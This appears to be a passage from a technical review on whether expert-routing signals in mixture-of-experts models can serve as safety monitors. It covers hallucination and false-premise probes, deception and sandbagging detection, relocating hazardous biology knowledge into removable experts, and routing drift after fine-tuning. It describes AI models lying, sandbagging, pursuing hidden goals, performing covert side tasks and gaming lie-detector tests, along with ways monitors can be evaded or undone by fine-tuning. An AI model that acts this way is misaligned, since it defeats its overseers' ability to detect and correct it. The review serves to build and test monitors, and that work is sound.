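An operator could also read every layer's hidden states, but in Qwen3-30B-A3B those contain 98,304 numbers per token, compared with 6,144 router logits. The larger number is a disadvantage when labelled examples are scarce, as they are for hazardous biology. Suppose a developer has 300 labelled texts. A linear probe on one layer's hidden state has 2,048 weights, enough to separate the texts perfectly under almost any labels, including random ones. A probe on that layer's 128 router logits could do so for fewer than 1% of random labellings, so a perfect fit would be much stronger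 evidence of a real pattern. Penalizing large weights reduces the problem for hidden states. Compressing the hidden states first is riskier, because the standard method can discard information the router uses, as Labzin and colleagues found when they tried to recover expert selections from compressed states.

### Questions about objects missing from an image

The most direct comparison comes from models that read images. Asked what colour the dog is in a photograph without a dog, such a model may answer "brown". *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) tried to detect false premises like this before the model answers.

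They used pairs of images, each made up of a photograph that contains an object and an edited copy without it, and asked the same question about both. For the tokens that name the object, they recorded the probability the router gave to every expert in every layer. They trained a linear probe on 20,000 pairs and tested it on 5,776 others. For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, they trained probes on other signals from the same tokens as well:

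| Signal | Numbers | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embedding of the object's name | 2,048 | 0.5000 | 50.00% |
| Hidden state, average of all layers | 2,048 | 0.9979 | 98.06% |
| Hidden state, last layer | 2,048 | 0.9980 | 98.16% |
| Hidden state, layer 3 | 2,048 | 0.9987 | 98.69% |
| Routing, layer 2 | 128 | 0.9836 | 94.33% |
| Routing, all layers | 6,144 | 0.9988 | 98.54% |

The text embedding must score 0.5 because the question is the same for both images. This design rules out the question's vocabulary as an explanation, which few other routing studies do.

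Routing and hidden states perform equally well for practical purposes. Routing scores 0.0009 higher than the average hidden state and 0.0001 higher than the hidden state of layer 3, but layer 3 has the higher accuracy. The hidden state does better when both come from the same layer. In layer 2, the best single layer for routing, the hidden state scores 0.9986 and routing 0.9836. Routing matches the hidden state only when it uses all 48 layers, which takes three times as many numbers as a single hidden state. It also requires the probabilities of all the experts, and a log of only the selected ones would probably do worse.

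Each routing feature corresponds to a specific expert in a specific layer. Expert 67 in layer 4 had the largest weight in the probe, but this was only 0.16% of the total, so there is no short list of "absence experts" for an auditor to check. A probe using only the 500 most heavily weighted features scored 0.9984. That is far fewer features than the full set, but still many to interpret.

The probes did much worse on OBER, a second set of images, where the AUROC fell from 0.9988 to 0.8095 for Qwen and from 0.9956 to 0.7781 for Gemma 4. The alarm threshold transferred even less well. With the threshold from the first dataset, the Qwen probe caught 99% of the missing objects in OBER but also wrongly flagged 69% of the images in which the object was present. When Guo and colleagues used half of the OBER pairs to set a new threshold, the probe caught 95% and wrongly flagged 39%. An operator who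 moves a monitor to a new kind of traffic would need labelled examples from that traffic to reset the threshold in the same way.

Editing may explain some of this. Every image without the object has been edited, so a probe could learn to recognise traces of editing, and those traces may differ between datasets. Removing something else from the photograph and leaving the dog in place would test for this, but Guo and colleagues report no such control. They also didn't try the hidden-state probes on OBER, so it's unclear whether routing or hidden states transfer better. That comparison would be more useful than the one on the original data, where both are nearly perfect.

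The probe was imperfect but still useful, because its false alarms did little harm. When it raised an alarm, Guo and colleagues asked Qwen to check whether the object was there. Qwen's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% on a sample from the first dataset. Across both datasets, false alarms turned 32 of 405 correct answers into wrong ones.

### Detecting made-up answers

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, combine routing with other signals to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. Their detector, InnerExpert, uses six signals from the MoE layers. One is router entropy, which is high when the router spreads its probability over many experts. Others measure how evenly the model has used its experts so far in the answer and how much the selected experts' outputs agree. Two more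 signals summarize hidden states and attention, which dense models also have.

They trained it on answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025, which another language model had labelled. A human agreed with 173 of 200 labels. On later questions and four other datasets, the best version's AUROC for whole answers averaged 0.91 in Gemma 4 and 0.88 in OLMoE. For identifying individual made-up tokens, the best averages were 0.75 and 0.76.

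To find out how much routing contributes, one would remove the routing signals, retrain the detector and see how far it falls. Fonseca and colleagues instead report how well each signal does alone. The table gives some of their results per answer, along with HaluNet, an earlier detector that uses hidden states and token probabilities but no routing:

| Signal or detector | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
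| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Entropy of expert use | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Gini impurity of expert use | 0.599 | 0.824 |
| Effective number of experts | 0.685 | 0.784 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| Attention score | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| HaluNet | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Router entropy is close to chance in OLMoE, and in Gemma 4 it is lower on made-up answers, when the theory predicts it should be higher. That theory, the clearest behind any of the signals, is that a router that spreads its probability across many experts might be processing a question outside the model's knowledge.

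Two other measures in the table give a sense of how precise these figures are. If $u_i$ is expert $i$'s share of use, Gini impurity is $1-\sum_i u_i^2$ and the effective number of experts is $1/\sum_i u_i^2$. Within a layer, each determines the other, so they rank tokens identically. Yet their AUROCs differ by 0.09 in OLMoE and 0.04 in Gemma 4, which can only come from how the scores are combined across layers and tokens. InnerExpert's lead over HaluNet is smaller, at 0.03 in OLMoE and 0.01 in Gemma 4.

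The evidence for routing is stronger for single tokens, where the best routing signal reached 0.675 in OLMoE and 0.626 in Gemma 4, compared with 0.639 and 0.551 for the best other signal.

The labels create a larger difficulty. Each model answered every training question twice, once with a passage containing the evidence and once without. Gemma 4 hallucinated in 85% of the answers without evidence and in 13% of those with it. A detector that knew only whether the prompt included evidence would flag 86.5% of the hallucinated answers and 14.4% of the sound ones, for an AUROC of

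$$\frac{1+0.865-0.144}{2}\approx 0.86 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.80 for OLMoE, so much of InnerExpert's score may come from detecting whether the model was given evidence. Answer length probably contributes too. With evidence, Gemma 4 often replied in a few words, and a one-token answer can use at most eight routed experts per layer. Longer answers use more experts whether or not they are true. Testing the detector only on answers of similar length, all given without evidence, would remove both shortcuts.

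Collecting all the signals made generation take about 2.5 times as long in OLMoE and twice as long in Gemma 4, because the method analyzes each expert's output as well as the routing. HaluNet added less than 10% to generation time. Logging the router alone should add far less time than collecting all the signals, but Fonseca and colleagues don't report a separate timing for it.

### Why an error detector does not detect lies

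A model deceives, as we use the word here, when it asserts something it represents as false. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, call this a knowing falsehood. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model states the fact when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, or its training must have taught it the fact. The definition excludes misleading true statements and makes no claim about intent.

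The question about the capital of Australia shows how this differs from error:

| The model represents | The model asserts | Error | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | no | no |
| Sydney | Sydney | yes | no |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | yes |

When models are asked for the capital of Australia, an error detector flags every model that says "Sydney", including one that is honestly mistaken. It misses a model that believes the answer is Sydney and says "Canberra" to mislead. An uncertainty detector may do even worse, because it can flag an honest model that has to guess and miss a deceptive one that knows the capital and is quite certain which false answer to give.

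So the results on wrong solution steps and made-up answers are not evidence about lying. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the model judges steps it did not write. The missing-object case comes closest, because Qwen described objects even though a probe could detect from its routing that they were absent. But the probe's success doesn't show that the model treated the object as absent when it answered. The probe also uses routing from the question, before the model answers, so its score is the same whether the model says "brown" or "there is no dog".

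### What is known about deception

No published study appears to have tested whether expert routing reveals lying, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or concealment. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that routing differed less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request than between refusals of different requests. Honest and deceptive answers to the same question may have similarly close routing, which would make deception harder to detect. A probe might still detect it by combining many small differences, so the question needs a direct test.

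Probes on hidden states have had more success, but they can mislead in ways that also apply to routing. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers on science and history questions. But all the lies came from prompts with the same role-play instruction, while the honest prompts were short direct questions, so the probe could have learned to recognise the instruction. When Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family. Both formats include an instruction to mislead someone, so even this result may partly reflect the instruction.

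Nyoma also introduced a useful control, a "naive liar", which is a model fine-tuned to give the same false answers as a lying model but without the lying model's training on true answers. If a detector reacts to the liar but not to the naive liar, falsehood alone can't explain the reaction. The control was imperfect because the liar's prompts contained a trigger word that the naive liar's prompts lacked.

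Hollinsworth and colleagues have better evidence. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a knowing falsehood, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. They then tested the probes on two models that deny, in the same words, having a hidden goal that only one of them has. A monitor that reads only text can't tell which model is lying, but the best probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. The models' different weights could also affect that score, but the probes also distinguished a single model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997.

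In another test, agents carried out a hidden task alongside the one the user had asked for. The strongest probe scored 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. One of the models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, is an MoE, so someone could rerun it on the same transcripts, log its routing and compare that signal with the hidden states.

Detecting sandbagging has proved harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which investigators had to find out which models were hiding their abilities. Hidden-state deception probes gave clearly higher scores for one sandbagging model, Cedar, but the scores for another, Oak, did not rise even when the investigators told it to sandbag more. Other behaviour also triggered the probes, and the investigators found no clean way to correct for that.

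### The missing experiment

A test of whether routing reveals lies should keep the question and wording the same and change only whether the answer is honest.

1. Choose an MoE model and collect several hundred facts that it states correctly under ten different plain wordings. Keep a separate set of questions on which it gives the same wrong answer every time. Those are its honest mistakes.
2. Turn each fact into two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"
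3. Put a rule in the operator's instructions, which the user doesn't see. In half of the prompts, the model must answer truthfully if the question carries the word "blue" and falsely if it carries "green". In the other half, the colours swap roles.
4. Keep the answers that follow the rule. Record the logits, the selected experts and the hidden states in all layers, at the end of the prompt and at the answer.
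5. Train the same kind of probe on each signal and test it on facts it has not seen.

Each colour and each answer ("yes" or "no") now goes with a lie half the time. Honest and deceptive prompts also contain the same words and are the same length. A word-counting classifier should score about 0.5, and if it scores higher, the prompts need correcting.

The probe could still be detecting false answers instead of lies, so the first control is to run it on the honest mistakes. If it flags those as often as the lies, it is an error detector. The second control uses cases where the rule requires the model to lie about one of these mistakes. The model will then give the correct answer while representing it as false, and a lie detector should flag that answer. A third control is a short story in which Sydney is the capital, so the model can answer "yes" to the question about Sydney as a true statement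 about the story.

The hidden-state probe makes a poor routing result easier to interpret. If hidden states score 0.95 and routing scores 0.55, the model represents the difference between lies and honest answers, but that difference has little effect on routing. If both score near 0.5, lying may not change either one consistently, or the probes may have had too few examples. With 200 lies and 200 honest answers in the test set, the standard error near chance is about 0.03, so a score of 0.55 would be compatible with guessing.

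A probe that passes should then be tested on another kind of deception without retraining. Sandbagging on WMDP would be a good choice, because a hazard monitor would particularly need to catch a model that hides its knowledge of biology. The model would answer the same exam questions once normally and once with a reason to appear ignorant. Here too, the reason would have to be worded so that its vocabulary does not reveal the condition.

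All of these are lies told on instruction, and a model that lies for its own reasons might route differently. *Did you lie?* (2026) also warns that a capable model could recognise a test of lie detectors and tell easily detected lies during it, while saving subtler ones for real use.

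## Testing whether the selected experts hold the knowledge, and training them to hold it

An expert that runs on nearly every biology text may store no knowledge of biology. It could be handling long noun phrases, which are common in biology papers, while the facts about viruses are stored in the attention layers, a shared expert or dozens of other experts. Such an expert can still help a detector recognise biology, but the model doesn't need it to give a dangerous answer. If the routing changed, the detector could stop flagging biology even though the model still had the knowledge.

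It is safer to assume the reverse, that an expert that stores something will usually run when the model needs it. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) examined 2,000 experts in small artificial models, where researchers can work out which input features each expert represents. Experts that represented more features cleanly generally ran less on arbitrary inputs and much more when those features were present. Experts in real models can probably store facts too. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* cites work on Qwen1.5-MoE that found experts specializing in pairs such as countries and their capitals. But a monitor has to infer storage from activity, and counting how often an expert is selected can't show whether it stores the knowledge.

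### Forcing tokens through chosen experts

One way to find out what an expert contributes is to change which experts run on the same input and see how the output changes. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this mainly in Qwen3-30B-A3B in *What MoE Routing Controls*. They started with example tokens for a concept, such as "prayer", "scripture" and "faith" for religion, and recorded which expert the router ranked first for each token at every layer. They then added the expert ranked first most often in each layer to the concept's path.

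While the model wrote, they raised the router logit of the path's expert $j$ in each of 16 middle layers,

$$\tilde r_j = r_j + s, \qquad s = 8,$$

and left the other logits alone. The router then selected its top eight as usual, so the chosen expert ran alongside seven that the router had picked.

The push also changes the expert's weight. The earlier toy layer has logits 0.8, 2.0, −0.5 and 1.0 and selects two experts. Adding 1 to the first logit is enough to replace expert 4 with expert 1, which then gets a weight of 0.45. Adding 8 would give expert 1 a weight of 0.999, so expert 1 would supply almost the whole output. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, and the push raised the chosen expert's weight to about 0.96.

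A push that strong might disturb the output no matter which expert it favours. Athmaram and colleagues therefore compared each path with a random path, which they made by giving the same push to one random expert per layer.

Their first test concerned the form of the text and used the colon, which Ye and colleagues had found takes different paths in Python code and in clock times. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the colon in code onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the output rose from 0.087 in the unmodified model to 0.792. With a random path it was 0.018. They describe this as a 44-fold increase over the random path, but it is a ninefold increase over the unmodified model. Some outputs were strings such as "188108824081", so the path made the model write digits without making it write sensible times.

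### Topics change the probabilities but hardly change the text

For topics, they built a religion path from Chinese tokens and measured its effect on English words, so the path could not work just by repeating its own examples. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the path raised the probability of English religion words to 7.1 times its level with a random path. For a second word list, kept out of the design, the ratio was 12.4.

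The probabilities were still tiny, rising from about 0.12% to 0.83%. In a related test the unmodified model was already at 0.29%, so the increase over normal behaviour is probably closer to threefold. The text the model wrote barely changed. A money path raised the probability of money words to 3.6 times the level with a random path, but they still made up only about 1% of the text, no more than with a random path.

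Athmaram and colleagues suspect that formats reach the text because they reinforce themselves. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. They tested this by forcing the clock-time path for only some of the 12 tokens that the model wrote:

| Tokens with the forced path | Share of digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| Fifth onwards | 0.41 |
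| All | 0.79 |

The first few digits clearly encourage more digits, but the explanation for topics may be simpler. At a probability of 0.83% per token, a model would write a religion word about once in 120 tokens, so a reader would hardly notice the difference.

The choice of expert affects the model's output. The religion path raised the probability of religion words to 3.7 times the level produced by other experts that run equally often, and to 6.6 times the level produced by experts with equally large outputs. These controls are stricter than a random path because they rule out that any expert that runs as often, or has outputs as large, would have the same effect.

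The expert's effect also depends on its weight. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42, a normal value for a top-ranked expert, religion words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts, the effect disappeared. (Rescaling raised the weights the expert actually received to about 0.55 and 0.27.) A log of selections would record the expert the same way in both cases, so a monitor meant to detect when an expert influences the answer should also store the weights.

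The same intervention worked poorly in other models. The religion path produced 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues propose that the intervention works on a topic if that topic has its own path, but their results don't fit this well. All six topics they checked had distinct paths in OLMoE, where the intervention had little effect, but only three did in Qwen1.5-MoE, where it had more.

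### What this means for a supposed biology expert

Athmaram and colleagues tried nine topics in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Religion and money responded strongly, law responded weakly, and medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time did not respond reliably. Some paths favoured the wrong topic. For example, the nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 5 and cut the odds of nature words by a third.

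Medicine is the closest of the nine to hazardous biology, so we shouldn't assume that an expert that often runs on virology text steers the model towards virology. The result also doesn't show that the medical experts lack medical knowledge. The test used neutral prompts and counted medical words, so it measured whether the experts steer the model towards medicine. An expert might fail this test and still supply the name of a virus's receptor when the text is already about that virus.

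Bandarkar and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge when they favoured medical experts while models answered medical questions in other languages. The models' accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. The two results are compatible, because experts could help with medical questions without turning an unrelated text into a medical one. But the higher scores don't show that those experts store the facts. The experts may only help the model use facts stored elsewhere.

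Removing experts is a more direct test of whether the model needs them. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), a study of image classifiers, gives a convenient measure. Let $y_c$ be the model's accuracy on class $c$ and $\hat y_c$ its accuracy without a particular expert. The relative loss is

$$d_c=\frac{y_c-\hat y_c}{y_c}.$$

When $d$ is computed for subjects, a fall in biology accuracy from 80% to 60% without the expert gives 0.25, and a fall in history accuracy from 80% to 78% gives 0.025. An expert that held all the model's knowledge of biology and nothing else would score 1 for biology and 0 for every other subject. In the image classifiers, experts came closer to this pattern as the number of experts grew.

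Athmaram and colleagues removed a single expert that the router had selected on its own, at one layer, on 64 prompts per topic. This lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points compared with removing a matched expert from outside the path, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.62 to a rise of 0.04, so the result is inconclusive. Removing one of eight experts in one of 48 layers may be too small a change to matter.

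Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, removed experts by subject and measured exam accuracy. For OLMoE, they removed the expert that was most active on each subject. They also built their own model, Monet, which has 262,144 experts per layer. Here is how the removals changed accuracy on biology questions, in percentage points:

| Subject of the removed experts | OLMoE | Monet |
|---|---|---|
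| Biology | −1.7 | −4.7 |
| Chemistry | −6.7 | −2.4 |
| Health | −4.3 | +0.6 |
| History | −5.0 | −0.5 |
| Law | −6.7 | +0.7 |

In OLMoE, removing the expert most active on law reduced performance on biology questions four times as much as removing the expert most active on biology, so activity did not identify the expert that mattered more for biology. The law expert may handle something required for every exam question, like the experts that dominate the ends of such questions in all domains.

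### Monet's quarter of a million experts

Monet does much better because its experts are very small and numerous. Park and colleagues built each expert from two halves, with 512 versions of each half. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations without storing that many separate networks. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability on that subject was at least twice as high as on any other. No expert in OLMoE met this standard for any of the 14 subjects, so they used its most active experts instead.

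The subjects of Monet's experts are still identified after training, by looking at the routing, but the removal test supports them fairly well. The separation isn't perfect, since removing the biology experts also lowered scores on health questions by 1.9 points. The 4.7-point loss is modest, but it may be a large share of what the model knew, because Monet models of about this size (1.4 billion parameters) scored about 35% on MMLU as a whole, where guessing gives 25%.

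The approach also worked on programming languages. Removing the Python experts from a version trained on code lowered its success rate on Python by 30.6 points. On average, removing one language's experts lowered the success rate on the other languages by only one or two points.

Monet shows that routing can be a good guide to knowledge if the architecture encourages it. But each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts, so the weights behind a biology expert are also used by many others. An operator who wants to monitor an existing model like Qwen or DeepSeek can't adopt this design without training a new model.

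### Moving hazardous knowledge into new experts

A developer can also choose the experts first and train the model to put the knowledge there. The basic technique is gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of training text can change. In an example from *Gradient Routing*, a talk on the subject, training updates only a few chosen weights on tokens such as "tree" or "forest", so what the model learns about trees should end up in those weights.

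This is easiest when the model is learning the subject for the first time. In *Gradient routing masking gradients to localize computation*, one of the technique's developers doubted that gradient routing would work on a trained model, which already has established ways of representing concepts. Jin and colleagues attempted this harder case in three trained MoE models, treating biology and cybersecurity separately. Their method, REX, has five steps.

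1. They add experts. In every layer they copy the eight experts whose use rises most on hazardous text, as in their routing count described earlier. They scale the originals down to between 30% and 70% of their strength. At full strength the originals would keep attracting the hazardous tokens, and at zero the model would lose too much general ability.
2. They apply selective gradient masking. Hazardous text may update only the new experts, and general text only the original ones. The router learns from both. On general text they also block the router from selecting the new experts, so the originals have to manage without them.
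3. They apply routing differentiation, two penalties that teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. They remove the new experts and the matching rows of the router.
5. They clean up what remains. A standard unlearning method called RMU changes experts in three early layers so that hazardous text produces hidden states pointing in a random, useless direction, while hidden states for general text stay close to what they were.

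The first penalty in step 3 depends on $\bar z$, the average share of routing weight that the new experts receive. For biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the target is at least 75% on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text, and the penalty is

$$6\max(0,\;0.75-\bar z)\ \text{ for hazardous text and }\ \max(0,\;\bar z-0.02)\ \text{ for general text.}$$

If the new experts get 60% of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × 0.15 = 0.9, and if they get 75% or more, the penalty is zero. If they get 10% of the weight on general text, the penalty is 0.08.

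An expert can enter the top eight and still get very little weight, so this penalty alone wouldn't keep the new experts out of the selection on general text. The second penalty deals with that. For each general token, it compares the highest logit of any new expert, $h_{\max}$, with the lowest logit that would earn an original expert a place in the top eight, $s_K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\bigr),\qquad \delta=0.1 .$$

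If $s_K$ is 1.00 and $h_{\max}$ is 0.95, the new expert misses selection by only 0.05. The penalty is then 0.05, and it pushes the two logits further apart.

In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including biology in Qwen3.5, the learning rate of the new experts was zero, so they stayed near-exact copies of the experts that Jin and colleagues had started from. Training weakened and retrained the originals and taught the router to use the copies. In these cases, "relocation" means keeping one copy of the knowledge in a known place while weakening the other.

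### What the model loses with the new experts

Jin and colleagues scored the models on WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. These are the percentages of correct answers at each stage:

| Model and subject | Original | After step 3, new experts attached | New experts removed | Removed and cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 81.8 | 62.9 | 32.4 |
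| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 79.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 49.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |

In Qwen3.5, removing the new experts lowered the biology score by 18.9 points. As a control, Jin and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, five times. Its biology score stayed at 78.9% on average, compared with 64.3% after they removed the new experts. The two kinds of removal had almost the same effect on MMLU. So the new experts supply hazardous knowledge that a typical expert does not.

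The control is still weaker than the ones Athmaram and colleagues used. After training, the new experts carried most of the routing weight on hazardous biology, while a random set of eight out of 256 carries very little. A fairer comparison would have removed experts that Jin and colleagues had not chosen but that received just as much routing weight on hazardous text.

Jin and colleagues emphasize a larger number, the rise in biology score from 32.4% to 80.8% when they put the new experts back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5. Since everything else in the two models was identical, they conclude that the new experts store the knowledge. But later parts of the model may have held that knowledge all along. The cleanup scrambles hazardous text in only three early layers. With the new experts back, most of that text goes through unscrambled copies in those layers, which may let the later parts use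 the knowledge. Putting the new experts back in just those three layers would show how much of the 48.4-point gain comes from avoiding the scrambling.

### How much knowledge stays in the rest of the model

The scores before the cleanup give a rough estimate. Qwen3.5 scored 81.8% on biology with the new experts, 56.8 points above guessing. Without them it scored 62.9%, which is 37.9 points above guessing. The rest of the model could therefore achieve

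$$\frac{62.9-25}{81.8-25}\approx 67\%$$

of the above-chance score without the designated experts. Across the six cases this share ranges from 56% for cyber in Qwen3.5 to 94% for cyber in Gemma 4. (It measures exam performance, so it is only a stand-in for the amount of knowledge.) REX never updates the attention layers, the embeddings or the shared experts in its first three steps, so whatever they knew about viruses at the start is still there. The original experts also forget only part of what they held.

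Fine-tuning provides better evidence. Jin and colleagues trained the cleaned-up models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, after removing its life-science subsets. Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, and Intern-S2's from 29.6% to 64.6%, nearly the same as their scores before the cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). A model can't learn hazardous virology from text without life science, so most of that knowledge must have survived the cleanup, which seems to have hidden it.

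The designated experts did help when they stayed attached during that training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete model and removed the new experts only at the end. The biology scores were then 42.8% in Qwen3.5 and 55.0% in Intern-S2, well below the other route. RMU by itself, as an ordinary unlearning method without new experts, let Qwen3.5 climb back to 78.3%. (Whether a routing signal survives such training is a separate issue.)

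Developers who train a model from scratch can prevent more of this leakage. According to Manifund's *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, a funding proposal by Krishna Patel, a model with 1.2 billion parameters learned medicine almost entirely in designated experts. Removing those experts left it no better on medical text than a model trained with about 250,000 times less computation, but barely affected other subjects. Restoring its score on a medical licensing exam took about 500 million tokens of medical training data. The isolation improved as the models grew. But medicine is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Patel lists virology and nuclear topics as future work and considers incomplete isolation in such areas the most likely reason the project would fail.

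### Experts trained on one kind of harm and used for others

Training an expert on a subject doesn't ensure that the router will reserve it for that subject. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) built SafeMoE, which has 18 experts, each trained on unsafe answers in one category of harm, such as cybercrime or threats to national security. The experts are adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the dense model Mistral-7B. The researchers then froze the adapters and trained only a router, using 800 safe and informative answers, to combine two adapters per token and layer with the aim of producing safe answers.

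The router used the adapters far outside their own categories. Those for national security, sexual content and public order each handled more than 8% of the work on average across all kinds of requests, where an equal split would be 5.6%, and were heavily used in many unrelated categories. Hashemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training texts for these three overlap most with other areas. (They measured this in a simplified version, which picks one adapter per token at the first layer and keeps it for the whole model.)

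Someone who saw the national-security adapter in SafeMoE's log could conclude very little about the request, because the router's training didn't reward matching adapters to topics. The router learned to produce good answers, and the national-security adapter was evidently useful for many of them. In REX, the two routing penalties provide the missing incentive to match by topic.

SafeMoE also shows how much safety can depend on the router. Without it, the individual adapters gave safe answers only 2.8% of the time, compared with about 91% for the full system with 18 adapters. Mistral-7B itself gave safe answers only 17% of the time, so the adapters made it even less safe. Hashemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with the weights can bypass the router and use the harmful knowledge directly. A routing alarm would be just as easy to bypass.

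### Whether a designated expert makes a better alarm

REX is a method for removing knowledge, and Jin and colleagues report no detection scores, but their routing measurements suggest that designating experts strengthens the signal. The eight copied experts per layer received 17% to 27% of the routing weight on hazardous biology at the start and 65% to 76% after training. On cyber texts, their share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. On general text, their highest share was 20.2%, in Intern-S2's biology version, which is well above the penalty's 2% ceiling but far below the share on hazardous text.

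An operator could therefore monitor just the share of routing weight on the designated experts, which are known before deployment. By contrast, a probe on ordinary routing has to learn a combination of experts from a limited set of labelled examples.

The model also depends more on the designated experts, at least in one version. If hazardous text avoids an expert that merely tends to run on biology, the model may answer just as well. But the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 scores 80.8% on biology with the new experts and 32.4% without them, so a request that avoided the alarm would also lose access to most of the hazardous knowledge, as long as nobody fine-tuned the model afterwards. If the cleanup is skipped, the model still scores 62.9% without the new experts, and the alarm could miss a good deal of dangerous help.

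But the shares of 65% to 76% were measured on the same collections of text that Jin and colleagues used for training. Nobody has reported how much weight the new experts receive on users' questions, which look different from biology papers. The figures are best treated as an upper estimate until someone repeats the measurement on new material, including questions in everyday language.

A more serious weakness is that the designated experts seem to hold biology knowledge in general. After the removal and cleanup, Qwen3.5's accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its accuracy on all other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. The removal seems to cause more of this drop than the cleanup, since Intern-S2's accuracy on the ten subjects was 85.8% after the cleanup alone but 68.2% after both.

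An alarm based on these experts would probably go off for medical students asking ordinary biology questions. Jin and colleagues used general web pages as their harmless text, so the router could keep both penalties fairly low by learning to recognise biology.

A developer could address this by adding ordinary virology of the same technical level to the general text, so that the penalties apply whenever the router sends permitted virology to the new experts. The router might fail to route permitted and dangerous virology differently, or the knowledge behind them might be too entangled to separate. Either result would be useful to know before anyone relied on the alarm. The developer could also use the same matched texts to test the alarm.

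For many deployments, switching the designated experts off is more useful than monitoring them. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train a model with a separate removable module for each sensitive subject. The model has no learned router. The operator decides which modules are active for which users, so there is no routing choice to monitor. Monitoring makes more sense for users who do get access, such as a laboratory that works on vaccines. A log of when the virology experts run could help an auditor decide which of the laboratory's conversations to read, although on most days nearly all of them would be legitimate.

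## Rechecking the signal after further training and under attempts at evasion

Developers usually keep training a model after they release it, and customers fine-tune their own copies. After this further training, the router may select different experts for the same input, which is called routing drift. A detector fitted to the old selections may then rely on a pattern that no longer exists.

### Drift on harmful requests

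Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measure drift on a harmful instruction $x$ by comparing the router's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Let $p$ be the probabilities in the original, safety-trained model with weights $w_{\text{align}}$, and $q$ those in the fine-tuned model with weights $w_{\text{ft}}$. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

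$$d(x)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}\,r(x\mid w_{\text{align}}),\quad q=\mathrm{softmax}\,r(x\mid w_{\text{ft}}),$$

which is 0 if the probabilities have not changed.

Suppose a layer has three experts and its router selects one of them. If the probabilities go from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the drift is 0.085, and the router still selects expert 1. If they go from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33), the drift is only 0.0003, but the router now selects expert 2. A log of selections can therefore change a lot when the drift is small, or change little when it is large.

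Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite separately on a harmless set of 5,500 ordinary instructions and a harmful set that mixed 5,000 dialogue summaries with 500 harmful examples. They then gave the models harmful instructions from a public benchmark and used another language model to judge which answers were unsafe. Drift and the share of unsafe answers grew throughout training on both sets, and both increased more with the harmful set.

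Drift correlated strongly with unsafe answers, but both grow with the number of training steps, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. Part of the drift may also reflect a switch from refusing to complying. Kim and colleagues measured drift at the last token of each instruction, and in OLMoE it was largest in the upper layers, which in some models are already preparing the answer's opening words at that point. If so, a monitor that averages over the whole prompt would measure less drift.

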